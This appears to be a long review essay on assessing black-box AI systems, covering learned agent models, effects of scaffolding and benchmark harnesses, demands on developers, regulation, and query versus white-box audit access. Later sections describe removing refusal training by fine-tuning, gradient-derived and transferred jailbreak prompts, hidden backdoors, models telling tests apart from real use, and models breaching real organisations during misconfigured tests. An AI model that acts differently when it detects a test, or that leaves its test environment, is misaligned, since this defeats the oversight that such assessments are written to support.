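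The result is a Markov chain, a set of states connected by arrows, each with the probability that the agent follows it next. Two steps with the same label can remain separate states if the agent tends to behave differently after them, perhaps because of something it learned earlier. The chain can therefore represent some of what the agent remembers, even though none of the labels are about memory.

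On one machine, a single response contained everything the agent needed to succeed. The agent used this information immediately in 30 per cent of cases and kept exploring in the rest. Someone who read only one successful record could not have known how often the agent kept exploring. But the chain doesn't explain why it did so.

Some of the chains were too big to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They reduced another from 41 to 7 by keeping the most probable arrows and merging states that the agent could cycle between. The second reduction made the chain easier to read but hid a step that was important for success inside one of the merged groups.

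To test whether the chains contained useful information, the researchers used them to guide two smaller models on the same machines. The larger of the two succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts without help, and in 23 of 60 when a program tracked its position in the chain and suggested one step at a time. The smaller model improved from 3 successes to 17 with the same help, but succeeded only once when it received the most common successful path all at once. These results are encouraging, though the system also stored commands from the original attempts, which may account for part of the gain. A comparison with hints taken directly from the records would have shown how much the chains added.

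ATLAS doesn't require the assessor to have a handwritten vocabulary, a list of capabilities or a simulator that can start from any chosen state. But it has the usual weakness of passive learning, since the chain can't establish which conditions the agent needed. Twenty attempts per machine are also too few to reveal rare behaviour reliably. And the same model chose and categorised the actions, which is an even closer relationship than the one Carro and colleagues warn about, where the judge and the model come from the same family.

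Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expect the method to work for agents that browse the web or write software, but so far they have tried it on one agent in one field. They have not yet tested whether users understand the chains. ATLAS is a plausible way to make assessment easier to transfer, but it must be tested in a second field to show that it does.

### Updating a description after the system changes

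*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* gives the example of a rover that collects rock samples. The rover used to need a battery at least half full, but after a software update it needs a full one. Mission planners who rely on the old description will send it out with too little charge, and it will return with too few samples.

A new assessment would mostly repeat the old description, since most of it is still right. Srivastava and Verma's tutorial covers an earlier program, Marshal, that keeps a description up to date by questioning a human expert who knows about the changes. Marshal learned more from the expert's plans and answers together than from the plans alone. The planners have no such expert, since the rover can't explain its own update and they don't know what the update changed.

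Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava's method, DAAISy, starts by using the old description and a short record of the updated system in operation to identify which entries may have changed.

New abilities are the easier case. Suppose a robot can't go straight from the lab to the warehouse according to the old description, but the record shows it doing so. At least one entry for that movement must be wrong. Every recorded step rules out some entries. If a fact was true before one successful use of an action and false before another, the action can't depend on that fact, and the assessor can correct the entry without a query.

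Lost abilities are harder to find, because a record of successful actions doesn't include actions that have become impossible. DAAISy therefore requires the system to use the shortest possible plan. If the old description allows a direct trip from the lab to the warehouse, but the robot goes through the factory, something about the direct trip has probably changed. DAAISy compares the two plans, finds the first action where they differ and marks every entry for that action as doubtful.

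It then blanks the doubtful entries and settles them one at a time with queries, as the interrogation algorithm does. The other entries keep their old values. The number of queries therefore grows with the amount of change, so a small update takes few queries to assess.

The researchers tested DAAISy on six standard planning problems, using a record of only ten steps for each. The table gives the average number of queries when half the entries in the old description were wrong. For the fresh assessment, the average includes only the queries needed to match DAAISy's accuracy.

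| Planning problem | Fresh assessment | DAAISy |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 15 | 6.5 |
| Miconic | 32 | 7.7 |
| Satellite | 34 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 316 | 61 |

The fresh assessment needed between 2.3 and 5.2 times as many queries as DAAISy, but it would have become fully accurate if it had continued, whereas DAAISy can stop with errors remaining. DAAISy's descriptions were nearly perfect for Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40 per cent of the entries had changed. When more than half had changed, they were at least 70 per cent correct in five of the six problems. A description with up to three wrong entries in ten is too inaccurate for deciding whether a robot is safe.

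The errors come from entries that DAAISy didn't mark. It finds the right value for every entry it marks, but marks an entry only if the record conflicts with the old description. If the rover collected no rocks during the ten recorded steps, and took no detour that hinted at the new battery rule, the updated description would keep the old rule. The paper's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what the assessor has observed. An assessor can reduce this risk by recording the system on the tasks that matter most to its users.

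The method also needs a system that reliably finds shortest plans. A classical planning program can be set to do this, but a robot that learned by trial and error usually can't, and neither can a language model. If such a robot takes a detour, it may have lost an ability or just planned badly. DAAISy also assumes a fixed vocabulary, so it can't describe a change that involves a new concept, such as a sensor the rover didn't have before.

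Nayyar and colleagues don't specify how much change would justify starting again. An assessor can't apply a simple threshold, because finding out how much the system has changed is part of the assessment. The assessor could instead run the updated system on some new tasks, compare the results with the updated description, and start again if they often don't match.

### From the model to the deployed product

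A system can also behave differently without any change to the model inside it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express this as

B = f(M, S, C).

B is the behaviour of the deployed system and M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding, which includes the prompts, memory, tools and user interface around the model. C is the context, meaning who the users are, what they want and who supervises the work. An assessor who tests M alone can predict B only if S and C are fixed or do not affect B.

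Their example is two medical products built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other has the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies, and gives no recommendation until it has the answers. Any test of the model alone gives both products the same result, although the second is clearly safer for a patient with an allergy.

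Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish evidence about the model, its individual responses, its interactions with users and its deployment within an organisation. They had two trained coders examine 16 benchmarks and found that most measured individual responses. None scored whether the model helps users check its answers, and only one gave any weight to whether users can influence how the model reaches an answer. The researchers drew their checklist, as they acknowledge, from research on how people work with computers, and a different one would have revealed different gaps.

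The researchers also tested whether scaffolding has a predictable effect. They ran three models with four kinds of scaffolding, from a plain chatbot to a prompt that told the model to help users verify its answers, and coders scored 180 transcripts. The verification prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for this kind of help from 0.42 to 2, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with all four kinds of scaffolding.

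The effect of the scaffolding therefore depended on the model, so an assessor can't test the two separately and add up the results. The experiment was small, with 15 transcripts for each combination, and unsurprisingly, a model can do better when its instructions name what is being scored. The experiment also varied only the scaffolding, so it provides no evidence about real users or workplaces. The medical example is enough to support the main point without it.

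One objection to the paper's position is that tests of models are the only kind that assessors can repeat and compare across companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that assessors could use a few fixed kinds of scaffolding for every model. That would make comparisons possible, but a product with different scaffolding would still need its own test. Another objection is that companies already monitor their products in use. According to the paper, they mostly monitor whether the product serves the company, for example whether users come back. The paper adds that a product can keep its users while giving them answers they can't check.

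### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A benchmark result from September 2026 shows how much scaffolding can affect results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

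| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores with the two harnesses were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. At equal levels of effort, the gap ranged from 36 to 81 percentage points. The harness also affected whether more reasoning helped. Maximum effort gave more than three times the score of low effort with the Standard harness, but effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7 per cent.

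OpenAI had complained about the test conditions in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argued that assessors should use the same settings as its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. It has an interest in higher scores, but the argument is sound if the aim is to predict how those products will perform.

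ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and now publishes both results. Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

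Neither score is much evidence of how Astra would perform outside the games. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A company that wants to use Astra for customer service would have to test it on that work.

### Which system the assessment describes

Verma's methods assume that the boundary of the system is already set. A café robot arrives with its planning software, arm and battery already assembled, and the assessor tests the whole robot. A language model can be part of thousands of products, so the assessor has to decide what to include in the assessment.

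TNW's conclusion that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while the product on sale is a model, is only partly right. The Provider Adapter uses features available to any developer, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex already use the same kind of memory. Someone who uses those products gets something close to the higher-scoring system. A company that connects the model to its own simple software may get something closer to the lower-scoring one.

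The right boundary depends on what the assessor wants to claim. A hospital buying a product needs a test of that product, with its actual prompts, tools and settings. A researcher comparing models should use the same harness for all of them. A claim that a model *can't* do something dangerous needs more evidence than either test provides, because somebody else may build a better harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. An assessor who had used only the Standard harness and concluded that the model couldn't complete these games would have been wrong, even though the test was accurate.

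For dangerous capabilities, the assessor should therefore try several harnesses, including the best one they can build or obtain, and report the highest result. This result is only a lower limit on what the model could do with better software.

### Demands on assessor and developer

An assessor who calls a method general should try it on a kind of system it wasn't designed for, and report how long the preparation took and how many queries the method used. Publishing the vocabulary and its rules would let the next assessor reuse them for similar systems. The report should also name the harness and give the version, settings and tools that Carro and colleagues ask for. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest also stating which deployed configurations the evidence supports.

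The developer has to connect each new system to a simulator that the assessor can use. Verma, in *User Driven Assessment of Adaptive Taskable AI Systems*, wants a common interface for this. The developer also has to give the assessor the same product that customers receive, and announce updates to the software around the model as well as to the model itself, because a change to the memory settings could matter more than new weights.

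These duties often fall on different companies, so an assessment of the finished product needs the cooperation of each. The hospital's supplier may write the prompts and choose the tools, while the model comes from a laboratory that has never seen them. The laboratory then can't give the assessor the prompts, and the supplier can't report a change to the model unless the laboratory announces it.

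## What minimal demands ask of developers

The fourth criterion in *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* is minimal requirements, which limits what an assessor can ask of developers. The limit matters because an assessor who wants a clear, accurate and general result keeps finding reasons to ask for more, such as a simulator's detailed states or notice of every update.

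### What the query-based method needs

To assess the café robot, Verma and colleagues need three things from its developer:

- the names of the robot's capabilities, with the kinds of object each applies to;
- a robot that accepts instructions made up of those capabilities;
- a compatible simulator, in which the assessor can set a starting state, run the instructions and read the result.

A capability's name only gives the assessor a way to invoke it. The developer might list "pick up", with blanks for a location and an item, and leave the assessor to find out when it works and what it does. A full query also contains a policy, a stopping condition, a limit on the number of steps and a number of attempts. The robot doesn't have to support all of this if the assessor can see the state after each step, because the assessor could then run the policy on their own computer and send the robot one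 instruction at a time.

The developer doesn't have to hand over source code or weights. The robot also doesn't need to support the user's vocabulary or the language of the assessor's description, so one interface can serve both a café owner and an engineer.

The method that Verma and colleagues used on the Zelda game needs the program to accept a starting state and a goal, instead of needing the list of names. This suits a developer who would rather not disclose a list, but it works only if the system can itself plan how to reach a goal.

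Some other methods demand more. The original GLIB requires the system itself to explore and learn, which Verma and colleagues consider a much higher burden. Methods that learn automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions, often assume a teacher who can tell whether the diagram is right and give a counterexample if it isn't, which nobody can do for a black-box robot.

A small interface leaves more work for the assessor. Srivastava suggests asking a manufacturing robot under what conditions it could build a given assembly, instead of testing its response to every situation. If the café robot could answer this kind of question about picking up an item, one answer would give the whole precondition. Otherwise the assessor needs about ten successful queries, two for each of the five predicates in the vocabulary. But the developer would have to build in the ability to answer such questions,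 and the answer would be only as good as the robot's knowledge of itself.

*Asking the Right Questions* offers a compromise for systems that can reliably predict the results of their own actions. The assessor asks such a system what would happen if it followed certain instructions, so the assessor doesn't need an external simulator. The description reflects the system's assessment of its own abilities, so if a robot overestimates its grip, the description will too.

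### The AI Interface Specification

Srivastava and Verma have turned these requirements into a framework that companies can license. *Independent Audit and Assessment Framework for AI Systems* (2024), a listing by Skysong Innovations, which licenses Arizona State's inventions, describes its two components. The AI Interface Specification sets out which queries a system should accept and which types of output it must return. The AI Assessment Tool generates inputs that conform to the specification and uses logic and ordinary language to make the resulting description easier to understand.

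Separating the interface from the assessor's algorithm is a good idea because a developer who has built the interface once can offer it to any assessor, and an assessor can improve the algorithm without the developer changing anything. The specification doesn't restrict a system's internal design or require access to its source code.

The listing is an advertisement, so it is weak evidence that the product works. It mentions health care, autonomous driving and financial services as areas where safety and reliability are critical, but the group's own experiments used planning problems, games and simulated robots. It also doesn't specify the queries or output types, which a developer would need to know to estimate the cost of compliance. It gives a case number, M24-040P, but no patent number.

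Charging for the specification could discourage developers or rival assessors from adopting it, and a common interface is useful only if many people adopt it. Publishing the specification for free and charging only for the tool would avoid this problem.

### How large a demand the simulator is

A robot maker can supply names and accept instructions with little extra work, because customers need both. The simulator is the largest of the three demands. Simulators are standard in robotics research, but an assessor uses one differently from an engineer testing a product before release.

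The assessor needs to start from almost any state, including states the developer never planned for. Until the assessor knows when a capability works, they may have to try it with every combination of objects. In a café with four locations and ten items, there are 40 ways to tell the robot to pick something up, and most of them fail because the item is somewhere else.

The assessor also needs the rules that connect the simulator's numbers to the user's predicates. In the café experiment, Verma and colleagues got these rules from the robot's planning software, so they received more from the system than the three items on their list. If a commercial developer supplied only those three items, the assessor would have to write the rules.

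A description learned in a simulator describes the simulated robot. If the simulated floor is always dry, the robot may never slip, however many runs the assessor makes. The assessor should therefore repeat some runs on the real robot.

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that users may not have access to a simulator, and they leave the question of when it is safe to give queries to a real robot for future work. Their method can work without a simulator where mistakes are harmless, but it would be slow. The café robot loses its charge in a fifth of its attempts to pick something up, so 50 attempts would flatten the battery about ten times. If each recharge took an hour, the assessor would have to wait about ten hours to describe one capability.

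### Test environments for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model may not come with a simulator. Bramblett and colleagues' method for black-box systems creates its own test tasks, but the agent still needs somewhere to carry them out. To test an agent that handles a company's email, the assessor needs an inbox of plausible messages, colleagues who reply, files, a calendar and perhaps the web.

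The test environment has to be realistic, because otherwise the results may not apply to real use and the model may recognise the test. It also has to be sealed so that nothing the agent sends or runs during the test reaches anyone outside. These aims conflict because the easiest way to give an agent a realistic web is to connect it to the real one, and every such connection is a possible way out of the test environment.

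In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. A fully sealed environment would have kept the models from reaching real organisations. A small outside assessor knows less about the models than the company that built them, so it could misconfigure a test too.

Verma's criterion covers only the burden on the developer. An assessor who improvises a test environment to spare the developer may shift the burden to strangers who never agreed to take part. For agents that can send messages or run commands, assessors can therefore reasonably ask the developer for a sealed environment, or for help building one, even though this is a much larger demand than a list of names.

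The assessor should still check that the environment is sealed, for example by trying to reach an outside computer from inside it before the agent starts. They should also be free to add their own tasks, because a developer who builds the only environment could leave out situations in which the product does badly.

### The argument from cooperation

The case for the criterion is a short argument about incentives:

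1. Outside assessment needs the developer's cooperation.
2. Developers cooperate less when an assessment demands more of them.
3. Assessors should therefore demand as little as possible.

Assessors can do some tests without the developer's cooperation. Anyone who owns a robot can give it instructions and record what it does, and anyone with an account can question a public chatbot. Assessors need the developer's help to use its simulator, to test a system that isn't on sale yet, or to learn of changes in advance.

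Developers plausibly cooperate less when more is demanded of them, but the evidence is thin. Verma told AIhub that manufacturers are often hesitant to share the internal workings of their systems. That supports leaving source code off the list of demands, but we can infer little from it about whether they would refuse to announce updates or supply a test environment. A survey of what developers have accepted and refused would be better evidence.

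Developers also have reasons to agree to assessment. Srivastava expects it to lead to wider public adoption, and Verma and colleagues suggest it could reduce a manufacturer's costs, because the manufacturer would no longer have to consider every environment in which its robot might work.

Public approval mainly benefits developers with good products. A developer who expects its robot to do badly has a reason to refuse any assessment, even a light one. But if the assessment makes only three simple requests, the developer can't easily blame the cost or the risk to trade secrets for its refusal, and buyers can draw their own conclusions.

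If developers cooperate less when demands rise, assessors have to weigh the participation they gain by asking for less against the information they lose. Suppose that ten developers each have a product with one serious fault. Nine of them accept a light assessment that has a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault, while only four accept a thorough one with a 90 per cent chance. On average, the light assessment finds 2.7 faults and the thorough one finds 3.6. If the light assessment had a 50 per cent chance, it would find 4.5 and be the better choice. Whether to ask for less therefore depends on participation and detection rates that nobody has measured.

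Kim and colleagues set five design requirements for third-party assurance, and none of them is to keep demands on developers small. They want an assessment to cover every stage of an AI system and to involve the stakeholders at each stage, which would almost certainly take up a lot of the developer's time.

### Laws and pledges

When Verma completed his dissertation in 2024, American policymakers were still debating whether outside assessment should be compulsory. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* cites a comment from OpenAI that voluntary commitments should suffice on at least some issues, including testing before deployment. It also cites a recommendation from GovAI, a research organisation, that developers of foundation models be required to commission third-party audits before and after deployment. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* recommended compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems,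 as far as regulators had the authority to require them. Farley and Lansang's *AI Auditing* (2025) drew on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors.

Some developers can no longer simply refuse external assessment. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate such a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that withholds this access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

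The Commission doesn't need the developer's consent for these models, so it doesn't have to keep its demands small. But it can use this power only to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The article doesn't give outside researchers in general a right of access, and it doesn't cover a café robot that contains no general-purpose model.

In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Yearly audits are closer than occasional investigations to the repeated assessment that Srivastava and Verma want. A developer may still give a legally mandated auditor only what the wording of the law requires, so it helps to have a precise list of what an audit needs.

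California's AB 1405, in the form legislators considered in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allow people to report misconduct by them. It wouldn't force any developer to accept an assessment, but it could reassure developers that worry about who gets access.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Verma's argument applies to it in full, because a company can withdraw if assessors ask for too much.

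Buyers can also put pressure on developers. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines two checklists for public bodies that buy AI, one from the World Economic Forum and one from the Canadian government. Under the Forum's checklist, developers should allow independent audits. Under the Canadian one, qualified experts should review a system before it goes into use. A developer that refuses these terms may lose the sale. Small buyers, such as the owner of a single café, have much less influence.

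Even when the law entitles assessors to test a system, they still need a suitable interface. According to the same article, "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." A regulator can order a company to open its robot to testing, but the order achieves little if nobody can start the robot from a chosen state or record what it does. The cost to small firms and the protection of trade secrets are also reasons to keep compulsory demands modest, whether or not developers would otherwise refuse.

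### Minimal and merely low demands

Demands on developers are minimal if they are the least that suffices for a stated purpose, which can still be a lot. An assessor who calls a list of demands minimal has to show that it is sufficient and that removing any item would make it insufficient.

NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* also ties access to the question under study. To find out whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes, a researcher may need only input and output data. If past records are enough, the researcher doesn't need the simulator that Verma's method requires. Commenters told NTIA that much more access may be necessary to assess the potential damage from malign use of advanced AI. Higher audit levels in *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* also involve more access.

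The table gives plausible minimal demands for four purposes:

| Purpose | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a hiring tool has discriminated | Records of applications and results |
| Describe what a café robot does on command | Capability names, a robot that accepts instructions, and a simulator |
| Test an email agent without risk to outsiders | The agent with its tools, and a sealed test environment |
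| Check whether a company collected its training data lawfully | Records of the data and its sources |

The Canadian checklist includes lawful data collection. An assessor is unlikely to establish this by querying the model, although *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* leaves open whether some checks on training data could rely on access to the model alone. Querying can also be insufficient when the assessment concerns only behaviour. Given the result in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, an assessor who must certify that a rule has no exceptions will generally need something besides more queries.

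*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that authorities should be able to approve an AI system for a specific use without an explanation of its internals. This would remove one large demand on developers. But the paper also says approval should depend on independent checks and monitoring after release, so a developer might have to supply records for as long as the product is in use.

More than one list of requests can be minimal for the same purpose. For example, an assessor could use a simulator, or test the real robot in a closed room with plastic plates. Either may be enough, and the developer can choose whichever is less of a burden. The assessor should therefore state the purpose first and give a reason for each request, so that a developer who objects can propose an alternative that still serves the purpose.

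Verma's three items place low demands on developers, but they aren't always sufficient to meet this standard, even for his own purpose. An accurate description can also depend on a fourth item, a list of the quantities that affect the robot's behaviour, as with the café robot's battery.

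## Whether query access is enough

Query access only lets an assessor give a system inputs and see its outputs. Verma's method needs somewhat more, since the assessor also sets and reads the states of a simulator, but it doesn't involve looking inside the robot's software. Researchers disagree about whether an assessor of general-purpose models can work in the same way. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs much deeper access. Cen and Alur, also writing in 2024, argue that every auditor should have query access, and that any further access should depend on the audit's purpose.

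### What each kind of access adds

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a certain poison. With query access, they can ask in many different ways and count the dangerous answers. Queries are enough to show that the chatbot can fail, because a single dangerous answer proves it.

A developer can also reveal output probabilities, a form of partial access that Casper and colleagues call grey-box access. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. An assessor who can see these probabilities can multiply those of an answer's tokens to calculate how likely the model is to give that answer, even if it has never given it. An assessor with queries alone might need tens of thousands of trials to see a rare answer once. However, the calculation covers only one exact wording, and the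 model could express the same content in countless other ways.

White-box access includes the model's weights and activations. From the weights, the assessor can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. They can use it to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of guessing. This works best on images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts and words can't, but approximate versions exist for text. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester is very unlikely to think of them. The assessor can also change the activations directly, which sometimes exposes a failure that is hard to trigger with any input.

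Activations can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An assessor with only query access can only collect conversations without such flattery. With white-box access, the assessor can train a simple program to identify from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a set of harmless conversations, but it isn't proof, because a more sophisticated program might succeed. Even if the program succeeds, the chatbot may still treat everyone alike.

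Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on new examples. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have undone almost all of this training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. If a fine-tuned chatbot explains how to make a poison that the examples didn't mention, it probably already had the knowledge. Such hidden knowledge matters if someone could steal the weights or if customers can fine-tune the model. White-box access includes fine-tuning, but a developer can also offer fine-tuning as a service without revealing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

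Finally, outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, source code, internal test results and conversations with staff, which can reveal why a system behaves as it does. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. In 2019, the company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have asked the company to justify the weighting much earlier.

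Documents also show what a developer knows about the risks its models pose. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, a draft of its internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a 2026 report, draws on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore compare what Anthropic published with what Anthropic's own reviewers had written, which it could not have done by querying the model.

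These kinds of access can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, an assessor who has read every document but can't run the model has less evidence about its behaviour than a member of the public with an account.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues first object that a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. Assessors have to guess which inputs matter, and they often miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger, such as hidden backdoors. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested.

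Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a response. If the chatbot refuses to explain the poison, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The two cases look the same to the user, but if the company removes the filter for a business customer, only the model's own refusal still gives any protection.

The results also depend on which questions the assessor asks, as with the medical chatbot tested only in English. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

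Explanations based on queries are often wrong. Assessors can change part of an input and see whether the output changes, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that common methods of this kind don't reliably identify what caused an output. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't solve this, because the explanation tends not to match how the model reached the decision.

A failed query doesn't show developers what to repair. They usually respond by training the model on the examples it got wrong, which can hide the fault without removing it.

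White-box methods address these problems better, but they also have limits. Casper and colleagues say that it is impossible to guarantee anything about a black-box system from finitely many queries "without additional assumptions". They suggest that an auditor could get stronger assurances by understanding the computation inside the model, but acknowledge that researchers have done this thoroughly only for networks performing simple tasks. An auditor with the weights of a leading model can search for failures more efficiently, but still can't guarantee that there are none.

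The gap between white-box and query access is also smaller than it appears. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of open models, then tried them on the closed ones. An outside assessor can do the same without asking the developer for anything. But this works only if the two models share a weakness, so an assessor can learn little about the closed model from a failed attack.

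Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which assesses models for developers and would benefit from deeper access. This is relevant to how much weight the paper gives to the drawbacks of such access, but it doesn't weaken the technical arguments, which readers can check.

### The case for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur compare four things an auditor might examine: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's structure, and the trained model. They argue that the first three aren't enough to determine how a system behaves. Developers can train many different models on the same data, and two models with the same structure may differ in accuracy or fairness. Only the trained model gives direct evidence about the product people will use.

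Query access is the weakest way to examine the trained model, but it lets auditors choose the inputs, including ones that describe situations that have not yet arisen. They can test a hiring tool, for example, before any employer uses it. Query access also exposes fewer trade secrets and costs less than deeper access, so auditors can repeat the same test often.

To decide whether an auditor needs anything more, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor first writes the rule as a quantity g that must not exceed zero. For a rule that a hiring tool *f* should select two groups at similar rates, this could be

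g(f) = | selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2 | − η,

where η is the largest difference allowed. The auditor then decides what to presume, how often they can tolerate a wrong verdict, and what they have to assume about where the data came from. Once they have made these choices, they can work out what evidence they need.

Suppose η is 5 percentage points, and the tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The gap is 10 points, but its standard error is about 6, so a compliant tool could easily have produced it by chance. An auditor who presumes compliance has to pass the tool, while one who presumes non-compliance has to fail it, because the evidence doesn't show that it complies either. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the auditor who presumes compliance can reject it at the usual 5 per cent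 level.

An auditor with only the employer's records may have only 100 applicants from each group to test. With query access, they can invent another 900, although invented applicants may not resemble real ones. The presumption also affects disclosure, because a developer presumed to comply has little reason to volunteer anything, while one who has to prove compliance has a reason to offer more data or deeper access.

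### Where the two positions conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the papers address different questions. Cen and Alur claim that query access is necessary, not that it is always sufficient, and they cite Casper's paper on its limits. Casper and his co-authors want auditors to have more than query access, but they don't suggest that auditors could do without it.

The two papers also address different kinds of audit. A hypothesis test requires the auditor to state the rule in advance, which suits a law on hiring tools. An auditor looking for dangers nobody has named yet can't calculate how much evidence would reveal them. Casper and colleagues are right to treat internal documents and white-box tools as ways for that auditor to decide what to look for.

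They conflict over the value of a standard test. Cen and Alur want a procedure that auditors can reuse across systems. They think auditors often don't need full access to a developer's training process, partly because auditors can't tailor a large-scale procedure to each system. But developers can prepare for a standard test. The auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the procedure and keeping the questions secret, though the questions must also be hidden from the developer's servers, which receive every query.

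There is also a conflict over whether the results reflect real behaviour. Cen and Alur point out that human recruiters can pretend to be fair during an audit, whereas they say black-box results for an AI system are guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice. That claim is reasonable for a tool that scores applications, but too strong for a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues found that all six of their models could do this to some extent. An auditor of such a model has good reason to ask for its activations, even if the rule under test concerns only outputs.

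### Whether the guarantees for planning agents answer the objections

Verma and colleagues prove that their method can produce an accurate description from queries, but their proofs rest on assumptions, such as a complete vocabulary and a system that stays the same during the assessment. The result is therefore consistent with Casper's claim that finite queries guarantee nothing without assumptions.

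Under these conditions, the method answers three of the five objections. The café robot's assessor doesn't have to try every situation. The algorithm chooses the questions, although they still depend on whoever wrote the vocabulary. The assessor can also use interventions to separate causes from coincidences.

The other two objections remain. If the robot fails to pick up a can, queries don't show whether the gripper slipped or the planning software sent the arm to the wrong place, and they don't show the engineer what to fix. The café owner may not mind, as long as the description gives the right probability of failure, but an engineer or an accident investigator would.

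The guarantees therefore suit systems with a limited range of tasks, a simulator that can start from any state, and relevant concepts that someone can list. A warehouse robot or an elevator controller could qualify, as could a household robot that does a few well-defined jobs and doesn't learn during the assessment. A general-purpose language model doesn't qualify, because no one can list its relevant concepts and its behaviour may depend on anything in a long conversation, including a hidden trigger that the tests miss.

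Even for the robot, queries can't fully rule out that an unlisted quantity matters or that the robot remembers earlier tasks. The developer could settle both points by showing the assessor the relevant part of the design. A small amount of outside-the-box access can therefore greatly strengthen the evidence from queries, and it is far less demanding for the developer than handing over the software.

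### Developers' concerns and the proposed remedies

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes from the developers' side how the Forum's member companies use outside assessors. Some assessors confirm the company's own tests, for example by running them again. Others apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

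The report says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and names training data and model weights as intellectual property to protect. Assessors sometimes want a version of the model with little safety training, to see what it can do without its safeguards. A leak of that version would be more dangerous than a leak of the public one, so the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it.

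Assessments also take time and resources. Repeating a company's tests requires a nearly identical model, detailed records of the original procedure and a lot of computing power. Reviews of a company's safety reasoning work best when reviewers and developers can discuss problems as they arise, but this takes time from staff who have other work.

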